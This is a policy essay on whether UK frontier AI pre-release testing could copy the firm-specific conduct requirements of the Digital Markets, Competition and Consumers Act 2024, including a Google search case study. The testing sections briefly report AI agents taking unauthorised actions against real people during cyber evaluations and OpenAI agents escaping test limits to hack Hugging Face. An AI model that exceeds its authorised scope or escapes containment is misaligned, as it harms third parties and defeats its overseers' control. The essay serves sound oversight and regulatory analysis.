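# Firm-specific conduct requirements under the UK's digital markets law as a model for frontier AI testing

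## Frontier AI testing in the UK and the choice between firm-specific and uniform rules

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) defined frontier AI as general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones then available, so the models it covers change as new ones arrive. Pre-deployment testing checks these models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards before their developers release them. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, does some of this testing. It has no legal power to make a developer hand over a model and relies on developers' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026).

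Parliament could put this testing on a legal footing in at least two ways. It could place the same duties on every developer above some threshold, roughly as the EU, California and New York have done, or it could let a regulator write separate requirements for each developer. British law already takes the second approach to protect competition. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can single out a powerful technology firm and write rules that bind that firm alone. The CMA cannot use this power to order a safety test of an AI model, so firm-specific testing rules would need new legislation. The open question is whether that legislation should copy the 2024 Act's design.

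### What a test involves

Testers mostly use evaluations and red teaming. In an evaluation, they give the model tasks and score the results. In red teaming, they act as attackers and try to make the model do what its developer meant to prevent. Many developers tie the results to a safety framework, a document they write to set out which risks they test for and what they do when a model crosses a threshold. In 2023 the UK government offered developers a set of optional practices. It suggested that thresholds be concrete enough for several observers with the same information to agree on whether a model had crossed one. It also conceded that the science of evaluation was too new for fixed tests to catch every identified risk reliably.

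The developer's own staff test the model, and outside evaluators, including governments, may too, partly to check the developer's claims. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the US runs its own checks alongside the British ones, and that Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to them.

Outside testers need different versions of a model for different tests. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test on a cyber range, a simulated company network that the model tries to break into by itself. The network had been through a security design review, and its builders had not deliberately left a way in. AISI ran three OpenAI models against it with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the scores measure what the models can do, not what a member of the public could get them to do. If AISI had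 received only the public version, it would have been hard to tell whether a failed break-in meant that the model lacked the skill or that it refused. Testing how well the safeguards hold requires a model with them switched on. AISI does this too, looking for vulnerabilities in the safeguards of leading systems so that developers can fix them.

A promise of "access" can mean different things. Access also carries risks, since each outside party given a powerful unreleased model is another place it could leak from. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, ran workshops on the problem and produced a matrix of the types of access and the risks each brings. The matrix covers only closed models, whose developers keep the underlying files private.

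No UK statute specifies how long testers should get, so the time depends on what each developer will agree to. The published timings are short. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI released its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, though testing may well have begun earlier. In July 2026, AISI carried out 122 cyber test runs in four days, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

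In those July runs, the models were working as agents, taking actions through software tools with little supervision, and AISI had given them internet access to mirror what a real attacker would have. It recorded 19 actions that nobody had authorised. AISI identified no resulting real-world harm, but the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that agents took sustained action against real people. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and resumed most of its testing around the start of October. A legal right to test a model would have been of little use for that work during the pause. Any law that compels access also has to address whether the tester can run the test safely.

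### AISI and its voluntary agreements

The government set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023, around the time of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and called it the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. AISI, which describes itself as a directorate of the science department, does research and testing but cannot license a model, fine a developer or stop a release. It therefore relies on voluntary cooperation. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) pointed out that such cooperation does not guarantee early access or the disclosure of incidents, and does not oblige a company to act when it disagrees with AISI about a model's safety. AISI has not asked for regulatory powers, and its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that it "is not seeking to mandate requirements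 for frontier developers".

The agreements are a patchwork, and no law requires developers or the government to keep to them. At Bletchley, developers agreed to submit new models for testing, according to Greg Clark, then chair of the Commons science committee, whom Rowe quotes in *MPs on AI*. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has since built up separate relationships with individual companies. It has a research memorandum with Google DeepMind, and its *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* covers its continuing work with Anthropic and OpenAI. Officials learn about upcoming models, and the companies get skilled attackers who report the vulnerabilities they find.

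Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, made the government's case for this arrangement in February 2026, in oral evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights for *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). Baroness Chakrabarti asked which regulators could block an AI system in advance. Narayan cited one set of conditions, on automated decision-making, and said that most other regimes check compliance after release. In his account, AISI provides the pre-release scrutiny that the regulators lack. This is a fair description of AISI's work, but it doesn't address what happens when a developer refuses to take part.

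### Access granted, delayed and refused

In May 2024 the Commons science committee reported that the AI Security Institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, and it asked the next government to name the companies and publish their reasons. The committee was drawing on reports in Politico, as Computer Weekly noted, so the scale of the refusals is hard to judge. The situation then improved, and by October 2024 the institute had reported results for four large language models and carried out several pre-deployment tests.

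The high point came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos but kept it from the public, fearing that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. AISI was the only government body outside the US to receive the model for safety testing. Security experts widely cited AISI's findings, and it is hard to see how a statutory power could have produced a better result.

The arrangement then came into conflict with US policy. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that on 12 June the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On its face the order also covered British government testers. The US later lifted it. On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without giving it to AISI. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from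 UK safety testing body* called this the first time that AISI had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, and noted that similar US organisations did have access. The company gave no public reason at the time. Ruberry's (2026) *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* reports that the decision raised fears in Britain that Washington alone would review frontier AI.

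Later that month, Stan reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026), following Politico, that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US officials had tested them. An unnamed US official said the aim was to secure American systems first and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Kelly reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) that Anthropic had declined to submit a model twice within a month.

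On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI would keep its early access after all. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which is about the time between the first press reports of the White House request and of its reversal. The interruption was almost six weeks if counted from the launch of Mythos 5.1. When Bloomberg pressed Narayan on whether the deal would last, the minister said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

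Testing in the UK faced two different problems over these three years. In 2024 some developers seem to have been slow or unwilling to provide models for testing, and a legal duty with penalties is an obvious remedy for that. In 2026 a developer's home government intervened. A British order to Anthropic or OpenAI would then have conflicted with instructions from the company's home state, which is the stronger of the two. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee observes that American and Chinese firms outside the UK's jurisdictional reach develop most of the leading models. Britain could still attach conditions to selling a model there. It is much less clear that it could make a company provide a model that is not on sale there, and Mythos 5.1 was available only to a limited group of partners.

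Conduct also differed between companies. The government said that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release at around the time that Anthropic was withholding Mythos 5.1. This could be an argument for rules that treat companies separately, or equally for a single rule for all of them, on the grounds that it would have removed the difference.

### One rule for all, or one for each

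A uniform duty is a statutory obligation that applies in the same words to every firm above a threshold. For example, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires every large frontier developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, among other things. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) examines how the state is implementing the act. A firm-specific requirement is an obligation written for a single named firm. A hypothetical one might read, "Developer A must give AISI its next model, with cyber safeguards disabled, twenty working days before release." A regulator might require more testing and a longer wait before release from Developer B, which publishes its models' files for anyone to download, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot recall a release.

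The choice between firm-specific and uniform rules matters because AI capabilities are changing quickly. AISI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra by about the start of September, and it had published results for GPT-6.2 Astra by 1 December. On the simulated company network, GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in, while both Astra models did so on every run they completed. (The Astra models faced no active defenders, and a setup error gave them some extra starting access.) If Parliament had written a cyber test into law in July, set just beyond what the best model could then do, the test would have been out of date by the autumn.

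Legislators can keep uniform duties from going out of date by writing them in general terms. A duty to publish a framework and follow it will still make sense in five years, but it leaves the developer to choose the tests. A firm-specific requirement can name the test, the version of the model and the number of days, and a regulator can rewrite it without going back to Parliament. But the regulator has to do this for each firm, perhaps several times a year, while dealing with a company that knows its own model far better than any official does. If each requirement takes a year to settle, firm-specific rules lose much of their advantage over a statute.

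Uniform duties look strongest on coverage. The AI Security Institute found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed on cyber tasks about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. A requirement imposed on one developer does not cover another that reaches the same capability half a year later until the regulator brings that company into the regime too. A uniform duty applies as soon as the second company crosses the threshold, provided legislators set the threshold sensibly.

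Firm-specific and uniform rules can also both start too late. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped their test limits and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, cited the episode in a letter to Narayan and asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). A rule that takes effect twenty days before release may miss an accident in the developer's own tests months earlier. Either kind of rule could address this by applying at an earlier stage of development.

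A country can also use both firm-specific and uniform rules. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal, combines a scale of hazard levels common to all developers with independent examiners who would work inside the companies and see each one's particular systems. It follows the model of federal oversight of big financial institutions and nuclear power plants.

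The 2024 Act's purpose is unrelated to AI safety, so comparing it with these options is an analytical exercise. Some of its procedures seem transferable. The CMA formally decides to bring a named firm under the regime (designation), then sets binding rules for that firm (conduct requirements), partly through discussion with the firm and those affected. The test for designation is not transferable, because it requires strategic market status, which means entrenched power in a digital activity, and market power is a poor guide to danger. A small laboratory with few customers could train a model that is very good at breaking into networks, and a competition test would not cover it. A similar regime for AI would need a trigger based on what a firm's models can do, and a regulator able to judge that. At present the CMA has the legal powers, but the people who can test models work at AISI.

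## How a conduct requirement is made, changed and enforced

The CMA's powers over individual technology firms come from Part 1 of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. They took effect on 1 January 2025, according to the CMA's *Summary of digital markets competition regime guidance* (2024). The full *Digital markets competition regime guidance* (2024), usually called by its reference number, CMA194, explains how the CMA intends to use the powers. The CMA may depart from this guidance with a reasonable justification and expects its practice to change with experience.

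### The tests for designation

The CMA can impose a conduct requirement only on a firm it has designated, and each designation covers a digital activity, not the firm's whole business. Under section 3 of the Act, a digital activity can be providing a service over the internet, providing digital content such as software, or doing anything else for the purposes of either. Providing a chatbot would plainly count, and training the model behind it probably would too. The CMA can treat several products as one activity if they have similar purposes or work in combination.

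The activity must have a link to the UK (section 4). It has one if it has a significant number of UK users or if the firm does business in the UK in relation to it. If neither applies, the CMA can rely on an "immediate, substantial and foreseeable effect on trade" in the UK, so a firm with no British customers could in principle qualify. An AI law could use this third test with security in place of trade, and could then cover a restricted release such as Mythos 5.1.

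The CMA must also find that the firm has substantial and entrenched market power in the activity. Section 5 requires it to assess this over a period of at least five years, considering what would happen without designation. Forecasting that far ahead is reasonable for desktop operating systems but would be guesswork for AI capabilities, which can change markedly within months.

The firm must have a position of strategic significance as well as market power. Under section 6, it has such a position if it meets at least one of four conditions: it has reached a significant size or scale in the activity, many other businesses use the activity in their own work, its position lets it extend its market power into a range of other activities, or its position lets it substantially influence how other businesses behave. An AI regulator might find it useful to ask how many businesses depend on a service,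 since a fault in a widely used model does more damage.

Section 7 also requires the firm's group to have turnover above £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK. The Secretary of State can change both sums with Parliament's approval. These thresholds keep small firms out of a demanding regime, but they would also exclude an AI laboratory with sales of £200 million, whatever its model could do.

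### The nine-month investigation

To open an investigation, the CMA needs reasonable grounds to think that it may be able to designate the firm (section 9). It must publish a notice of the investigation's scope, consult the public on its proposed decision and give the firm a final decision within nine months (sections 11 to 14). It can extend the deadline once, by up to three months, for special reasons. It can also extend the deadline for as long as someone's failure to answer a formal demand for information holds up the work (sections 104 and 105).

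If the CMA misses the deadline, the Act treats it as having decided not to designate the firm. This default protects companies from open-ended investigations into their market position, and that seems fair. In a safety regime, the same default would leave a dangerous developer outside the rules because officials missed a deadline.

A designation lasts five years (section 18). The CMA can reconsider it at any time and must begin a new investigation at least nine months before it expires. If that investigation overruns, the designation lapses.

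The current strategic market status investigation, into Microsoft's business software, is the fourth since the regime began, according to SCL's *CMA launches strategic market status investigation into Microsoft’s business software ecosystem* (2026). In its invitation to comment, the CMA listed productivity software, operating systems for PCs and servers, database systems and security software. It asked whether bundling, default settings and limits on interoperability (how well products from different companies work together) make it harder for customers to switch.

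The CMA's *Microsoft’s business software ecosystem* (2026) gives the timetable. The CMA launched the case on 14 May 2026 and took initial comments until 4 June. It hired Jigsaw Research to study how UK customers choose business software and whether they could switch, and planned to gather evidence over the summer through formal notices and meetings. On 16 October it proposed designation, which would cover five digital activities, according to EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026). The products involved have more than one million users among UK businesses and public bodies, according to CMA figures that Salvador (2026) reports in *UK regulator proposes new oversight of Microsoft business software*. The CMA published the responses on 2 December, and the page for its *Proposed decision* (2026) gives 13 February 2027 as the statutory deadline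 for the final decision.

The timetable gave Microsoft many chances to influence the outcome, through introductory meetings, written responses at two stages, further meetings and an opportunity to address the decision-makers in person. The CMA also planned to show Microsoft and others extracts from its draft documents so that they could identify confidential material. A committee makes the decision, and under section 106 of the Act at least half its members must be non-staff members of the CMA's board or members of its independent panel.

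Nine months is a long time in AI, but the delay matters less for established developers, because a designation applies to the firm and stays in place as its models change. A regulator could designate the leading developers once, in advance. A newcomer is harder to cover, because it could reach a dangerous capability in month one and remain outside the regime until month nine.

Designation only allows the CMA to impose requirements. The CMA may consult on a first requirement while it consults on the designation (sections 13 and 24), which saves some months. It has named areas for possible further work on Microsoft, which EconoTimes reports include AI features, cloud licensing, interoperability and security software. The concern with AI features is whether business customers can choose a competitor's AI tools, not whether the tools could be misused.

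### What a requirement may contain

The CMA can impose a conduct requirement only for one or more of three objectives, which section 19 of the Act sets out:

- **Fair dealing:** the firm treats users and potential users fairly and deals with them on reasonable terms.
- **Open choices:** users can choose freely and easily between the firm's services and those of other firms.
- **Trust and transparency:** users have the information they need to understand the services and make properly informed decisions about them.

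The requirement must also belong to a type on the closed list in section 20. Five of the types oblige the firm to do something: trade on fair and reasonable terms; run effective processes for complaints and disputes; give users clear and accurate information; explain changes that would materially affect users and give them reasonable notice; or present options and default settings so that users can make informed decisions in their own interests.

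The other eight types prevent a firm from doing something. The CMA can stop it from:

- discriminating between users
- favouring its own products over other firms'
- using its other activities to strengthen its position in the designated one
- requiring or encouraging users of one product to take another
- restricting interoperability
- restricting whether or how people use the designated service
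- using data unfairly
- restricting people's use of other firms' products.

The CMA could not base a safety test on any of this. All three objectives concern people who use a service or might do so, while the victims of a model that breaks into networks may never have used it. Section 118 defines use broadly enough to include indirect interaction with a service, and a lawyer might argue, at a stretch, that a company under attack from an AI agent is interacting with it. But the CMA would still have to show that a test served fair treatment, free choice or informed decisions, and a confidential test for a government body serves none of these directly.

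The duty to inform users comes closest to a testing requirement. If the CMA designated a firm for an AI assistant, it could perhaps make the firm tell customers what its safety tests had found, but the firm would still choose the tests. The duty to give notice of changes might warn users before a new model is launched, but it would not give anyone a right to examine the model.

The Secretary of State can amend the list of types of conduct requirement in section 20 by regulations, with Parliament's approval, but section 19 contains no matching power to change the objectives. If ministers added a type called "submit to safety testing", it would not meet any of the objectives in section 19, so testing rules of this kind need a new Act of Parliament.

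### Designing the requirement

Under its guidance, the CMA first decides what it wants a requirement to achieve, then looks for permitted requirements that would achieve it, and then considers whether they are proportionate. It can prescribe an outcome and leave the method to the firm, or prescribe actions. It can also choose how much detail to include.

Under its guidance, the CMA leans towards prescribing an outcome when the result is measurable and outsiders can easily check it. When outsiders cannot easily check the result, it will typically prescribe actions, starting with fairly general ones. It is more likely to add detail when the firm has failed to comply effectively with a general requirement, or when a clear and persistent problem calls for specific steps. It can also be more directive from the start if the situation merits it.

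Applied to AI, these principles would favour requiring actions rather than outcomes. Neither the regulator nor the developer can verify in advance that a model will not help anyone to attack a power station, but anybody can see whether the developer gave AISI the model before release. The CMA's preference for starting with general requirements suits safety testing less well. A developer told only to "arrange adequate external testing" could choose a friendly tester, give it two days and provide only the public version of the model, and the regulator would find out after release. An AI regulator would probably need to specify the version and the time allowed from the start.

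Under the guidance, a requirement is proportionate if it passes four tests. It must be effective in achieving its aim and no more onerous than the aim needs. If several options would work equally well, it must be the least onerous of them. Its disadvantages must not be disproportionate to its aim. The CMA considers the effects on the firm, other companies, users and the wider market, but does not usually try to quantify them exactly. User safety is one of the effects it weighs before imposing a competition rule.

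These four tests would work for AI with little change to the wording, but the evidence would be harder to weigh. The CMA expects the firm and other interested parties to identify the likely effects of a requirement and provide evidence of them. A developer could estimate quite precisely the sales it would lose from a twenty-day delay. The benefit would be a somewhat lower chance of a rare disaster, and nobody can estimate that reduction with much confidence. A regulator that gave more weight to the lost sales because they were better documented would require too little testing.

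### Consultation and the participative approach

Before imposing a requirement, the CMA must consult the public and publish either the proposed text or a description of it (section 24 of the Act). The final notice must give the CMA's reasons, the objective and type it relies on, the expected benefits and the date when the requirement takes effect (section 21). The Act sets no minimum length for the consultation and no deadline for imposing the requirement.

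The guidance goes further than this statutory minimum. The CMA plans to talk to the firm and others throughout the process, and it may invite comments on a problem before choosing a solution. It may also publish interpretative notes to explain what a broadly worded requirement means in practice. This is usually called the participative approach. It is attractive for AI because the developer knows how its model works and how long a given test takes to set up, but it also gives the developer repeated opportunities to argue for a weaker requirement. In competition cases, rivals and business customers argue for a stronger one and often have money at stake. A safety regulator would hear from researchers and campaigners, most of whom have less money and no access to the model.

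Publishing a test can help a developer prepare for it and may show attackers what to try. The Act already largely addresses this problem by allowing the CMA to consult on a description instead of the full text, and to redact what it publishes to protect confidential information (section 113).

### Changing and ending a requirement

The CMA must keep each requirement under review, including whether the firm is complying and whether the requirement works (section 25). To change one, it gives the firm a revised notice. In the Act, "imposing" a requirement includes varying it (section 19), so even a small variation needs its own public consultation. Revoking a requirement also needs one. A requirement that isn't revoked ends when the firm's designation does, unless the CMA makes transitional arrangements. The CMA can still pursue breaches from when the requirement was in force.

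The duty to consult before changing a conduct requirement weakens the argument that a regulator can rewrite firm-specific rules quickly. If a requirement named a particular cyber test and the next model made that test useless, the regulator would have to consult before replacing it with a harder one. A drafter could avoid this by requiring the developer to undergo "the tests on AISI's current list", which AISI could update by itself. That would be faster, but it would give AISI a power over companies that nobody had consulted on.

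The rules on pro-competition interventions, in Chapter 4 of Part 1, are a little more flexible. The CMA uses these interventions to address the causes of weak competition, and they can include binding orders. It can replace an order without consultation if the new version is not materially different (section 54). It can also impose a requirement on a trial basis, for instance on a proportion of the firm's users, to find out what works (section 51). Trials would be valuable in AI testing, which is still experimental. But an intervention requires an investigation of up to nine months, and the CMA then has four months to make the order, or six if it has special reasons.

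Chapter 5, on mergers, contains the nearest thing in Part 1 to a pre-release check. A designated firm must report certain acquisitions and joint ventures worth at least £25 million to the CMA before they take place (section 57), and a waiting period applies (section 63). A similar rule for model releases would require the company to give notice, then wait while officials decide whether to look more closely.

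### Officers, reports and the power to order a test

Every firm under a conduct requirement must have a nominated officer, a senior manager who monitors compliance and cooperates with the CMA (section 83 of the Act). The firm must also send the CMA regular compliance reports, in a form and at intervals that the CMA chooses, and the CMA can make it publish them or a summary (section 84). Both duties would transfer easily to AI, and the nominated officer would give the regulator a named person to contact when a developer's account of its testing seems inconsistent or implausible.

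Under section 69, the CMA can require anyone to provide information relevant to its digital markets functions. It can also make a firm generate new information, and for that purpose it can order the firm to change its usual conduct or "to perform a specified demonstration or test". The Act's definition of information includes data, code and algorithms, and the power applies wherever the firm stores them.

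The CMA can already order a technology firm to run a test, and in principle the test could involve an AI model. Suppose the CMA had designated Microsoft, and Microsoft refused to connect a competitor's AI assistant to its software, saying the assistant was insecure. The CMA could order Microsoft to run a security test and show the results, because they would help the CMA decide whether the refusal was justified. It could not order the same test to find out whether the assistant might help a criminal.

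Section 69 also differs from what AISI does in that the firm performs the test itself and reports the result. The CMA can send people to observe only if the firm has failed to comply with an information notice or to help an expert appointed by the CMA, whether or not it is under investigation for a breach (section 71). A developer might therefore satisfy the notice by running a weak version of a test that reveals little. Knowingly or recklessly giving the CMA false or misleading information is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison (sections 94 and 98), but a developer could run a weak test and report the result without lying.

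Section 79 comes closer to AISI's kind of access. It lets the CMA commission a report from a "skilled person", an outside expert, on a subject that the CMA specifies. The CMA can appoint the expert itself or make the firm appoint one whom the CMA has approved, and it can make the firm pay. The firm must give the expert all the help that the work reasonably requires, including access to staff, equipment and services. It need not give access to staff, premises or equipment outside the UK, but it must provide information and services from abroad. A regulator with this power could therefore appoint AISI to test an American developer's model over the internet. It could do so before designating the developer, because section 79 also applies to firms that are still under investigation for designation.

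### When a firm breaks a requirement

The CMA can open a conduct investigation if it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, and it normally has six months to announce its findings (sections 26 and 30 of the Act). It must consider what the firm has to say before finding a breach. It can then make an enforcement order to end the breach, prevent a repeat or deal with the damage (section 31).

Six months is far too slow to stop the release of an untested model, but the CMA can act faster by making an interim enforcement order. Once it has opened an investigation, it can make one to prevent significant damage to particular people, to prevent conduct that would undermine its later action, or to protect the public interest (section 32). It must hear from the firm first unless doing so would make the order much less effective. An AI regulator could keep section 32 almost word for word.

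The regulator would need to write the underlying requirement carefully. Section 26 applies only when the CMA suspects that a breach has already occurred. If a testing rule's only deadline is the release date, the regulator cannot act until the public has the model. If the rule set an earlier deadline, such as handing over the model within a week of completing its training, the regulator could spot a refusal while there was still time to act.

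A firm can avoid a finding of breach through the countervailing benefits exemption in section 29. It must satisfy the CMA that its conduct benefits users, that these benefits outweigh any harm to competition, and that they could not exist without the conduct. The conduct must also be proportionate and must not eliminate effective competition. If the CMA agrees, it must close the case, and the firm legally counts as not having broken the requirement.

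A developer would be tempted by this exemption, because it could argue that releasing a model early, without the required test, had helped thousands of companies find and repair flaws in their software. This might be true, but no one would know what the test would have found. Asking permission beforehand makes more sense for safety. The Act has a small precedent in section 31, which lets the CMA consent to conduct that would otherwise breach an enforcement order.

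The firm can also offer a commitment during the investigation (section 36). If the CMA accepts it, the commitment becomes legally binding and the CMA drops that part of the case. The CMA can reopen it if circumstances change materially, or if it has reason to suspect that the firm has breached the commitment or supplied misleading information. Section 56 allows similar commitments on wider competition problems. A promise made outside these two sections does not have the same legal force, which matters for the commitments Apple and Google have given on their app stores.

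One enforcement tool applies only to payment terms. If a firm has breached an enforcement order by failing to agree fair payment terms with another business, the CMA can ask both sides for their final offers and impose one of them (sections 38 to 45). The threat of this encourages both sides to be reasonable, since an extreme offer will probably lose. The tool has no use in safety testing, where the two sides are not dividing a sum of money. If a developer proposes two days for a test and the tester wants thirty, the regulator should not have to choose between them when neither period is long enough for a sound test.

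Anyone who suffers loss because a firm has breached a conduct requirement or a binding commitment can also sue for damages or an injunction (section 101), and a final CMA decision that the firm was in breach binds the court (section 102). For AI, the hard part would be proving causation. The victim of a cyberattack would have to show that the test the developer failed to run would have found the weakness, and that the developer would then have fixed it.

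### Penalties

The maximum penalty depends on what the firm has done wrong. Under sections 85 to 88 of the Act, the CMA calculates it from the worldwide turnover of the firm and the rest of its group. For a firm with turnover of £50 billion a year, average daily turnover is about £137 million, and 5% of that is about £6.85 million.

| Failure | Fixed cap | Daily cap | Maximum at £50 billion turnover |
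|---|---|---|---|
| Breaching a conduct requirement | 10% of annual turnover | None | £5 billion |
| Breaching an order or a binding commitment | 10% of annual turnover | 5% of daily turnover | £5 billion, plus about £6.85 million a day |
| Failing to meet an investigative demand, such as an order to run a test | 1% of annual turnover | 5% of daily turnover | £500 million, plus about £6.85 million a day |

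Daily penalties start only after the CMA serves a provisional penalty notice (section 90). At the maximum rate, they would take two years to reach £5 billion, so for a large firm the fixed penalty is the serious threat. The CMA can also fine some individuals up to £30,000, plus £15,000 a day. These include a nominated officer who fails, without reasonable excuse, to prevent the firm from breaching its reporting duties.

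Penalty caps based on turnover work less well against a company that poses dangers out of proportion to its sales. For an AI laboratory with turnover of £200 million, the cap would be £20 million for a fixed penalty and about £27,000 for a daily one. A laboratory with wealthy investors might treat that as a cost of launching first. A safety law could set a minimum figure for the cap, or rely more on orders to stop.

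The CMA can penalise a firm for breaching a conduct requirement only if the firm had no "reasonable excuse". Under a British AI testing law with the same rule, Anthropic could have cited the US order of June 2026 against foreign access to its models as its excuse. The Act gives no direct guidance on whether such an excuse should succeed. It would be better if Parliament settled this in advance for AI.

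Besides imposing fines, the CMA can ask a court to enforce its orders and binding commitments (section 100). That section does not cover conduct requirements themselves, so the CMA would have to investigate a breach and make an interim or final order before going to court.

### Challenging the CMA

A firm that objects to a designation or a requirement, or anyone else with a sufficient interest, can ask the Competition Appeal Tribunal, a specialist court, to review it. They can also challenge a decision not to act (section 103 of the Act). The tribunal applies the principles of judicial review, which broadly means it checks whether the CMA acted lawfully, fairly and rationally but does not make the decision afresh. It can quash a decision and send it back to the CMA. The decision remains in force during the review unless the tribunal directs otherwise. Appeals against penalties follow a separate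 route, under section 114 of the Enterprise Act 2002.

This standard favours the regulator, which is mostly an advantage for AI testing. A developer could not delay a test just by suing, and judges would not have to decide which of two cyber evaluations was better. The drawback is that officials can be wrong about new science, and a full appeal would expose their mistakes more reliably. The standard is easier to defend if the regulator has real technical expertise, which is another reason to involve AISI. Under section 108, the financial and communications regulators can recommend that the CMA use its powers, and the CMA must respond with reasons within 90 days. AISI could have the same right, with a much shorter deadline.

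### Which parts could carry over to AI testing

| Part of the Act | Sections | Fit | Reason or change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoned, published notices | 21, 113 | Unchanged | Redaction can protect sensitive test details |
| Interim enforcement orders | 32 | Unchanged | They can be quick and already cover the public interest |
| Binding commitments | 36 | Unchanged | The regulator can reopen the case if the firm breaks its word |
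| Skilled-person reports | 79 | Unchanged | AISI could be the skilled person |
| Nominated officer and compliance reports | 83, 84 | Unchanged | Neither depends on competition |
| Tribunal review | 103 | Unchanged | A challenge does not automatically suspend a test |
| Levy on designated firms to cover the regulator's costs | 110 | Unchanged | Developers would pay for their own supervision |
| UK link | 4 | Alter | Add effects on security to effects on trade |
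| Investigation deadline | 14 | Alter | Shorten it, and do not release the firm if officials are late |
| Objectives and permitted types | 19, 20 | Alter | Keep a closed list, but write it for safety |
| Consultation on every variation | 19, 24 | Alter | Add a fast route for updating tests |
| Countervailing benefits exemption | 29 | Alter | Replace it with permission sought before release |
| Trial requirements | 51 | Alter | Allow trials without a long competition investigation |
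| Notice and waiting period for mergers | 57, 63 | Alter | Apply them to model releases |
| Power to order a test | 69 | Alter | Let an outside tester run it |
| Penalty caps | 86, 88 | Alter | Set a minimum cap for developers with low turnover |
| Private claims | 101 | Alter | Decide how a victim can prove causation |
| Market power and strategic significance | 5, 6 | Does not fit | Replace them with a test of what the firm's models can do |
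| Turnover condition | 7 | Does not fit | A small developer can build a dangerous model |
| Final offer mechanism | 38–45 | Does not fit | It settles disputes over payment |

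## Google search: from designation to the first conduct requirements

Google's search engine is one of the first products to go through this procedure. Google was adding generative AI to search while the CMA was writing the rules, so the case also shows how the procedure works when a product keeps changing.

The CMA opened its investigation on 14 January 2025, according to its case page, *Google's general search and search advertising services*. It designated Google on 10 October, three days before the statutory deadline. The CMA's *Strategic market status investigation into Google's general search services* (2025) explains that it did so because Google handled more than 90% of general search queries in the UK and no traditional rival had grown materially relative to it for at least fifteen years. Responding for Google in *The CMA's designation of Google Search*, Bethell (2025) wrote that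 British users had often received the company's new products months before other Europeans, presumably to warn that heavy rules could end this.

| Date | Step | Days since opening |
|---|---|---|
| 14 January 2025 | CMA opens the investigation | 0 |
| 24 June 2025 | CMA proposes designation | 161 |
| 10 October 2025 | CMA designates Google | 269 |
| 28 January 2026 | CMA proposes conduct requirements | 379 |
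| 3 June 2026 | CMA imposes the publisher requirement | 505 |
| 17 June 2026 | CMA imposes the fair ranking and data portability requirements | 519 |
| 23 September 2026 | CMA revises its user choice proposals | 617 |
| 3 December 2026 | Most of the publisher requirement takes effect | 688 |
| 17 December 2026 | Google's deadline for complying on fair ranking | 702 |
| 3 March 2027 | The rest of the publisher requirement takes effect | 778 |

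The data portability requirement is the simplest. Under the CMA's *Google search data portability conduct requirement* (2026), Google must provide free tools for transferring a user's search history to another company if the user authorises the transfer. The recipient might be a rewards platform or a company offering discount codes.

The user choice requirement has progressed the most slowly. Google would have to offer people a choice of search service when they first use an Android phone or the Chrome browser, and again every year. In September the CMA (2026) revised the proposal so that AI assistants such as ChatGPT could appear among the options. It took comments until 9 October and expected to decide by the end of the year. It was still analysing the responses when it published them on 26 October (CMA, *Google's general search services*, 2026).

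### Which AI products the designation covers

A designation covers an activity, so the CMA had to decide which of Google's AI products counted as search. It defined general search as a service that searches the web, and can draw on other sources, to return information on any subject. This includes AI Overviews (generated answers on Google's results page) and AI Mode (a tab in Google Search that gives AI-generated answers). Google agreed that both counted as search, and no respondent to the consultations asked the CMA to exclude them.

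The Gemini assistant was harder to classify. Gemini sometimes "grounds" its answers in Google Search, meaning that it sends the search engine a query and takes the results into account when it writes a reply. Google told the CMA that this happened for only a minority of prompts. The CMA concluded that Gemini was not a search engine because it was, in this respect, a user of search.

The CMA also found that some people used AI assistants much as they would use a search engine, and most assistant users in its qualitative research expected to do so more. But all queries to the main assistants combined came to only 5% to 10% of the volume of Google searches, and Gemini's share was below 1%. The CMA called the evidence mixed and left Gemini out of the designation.

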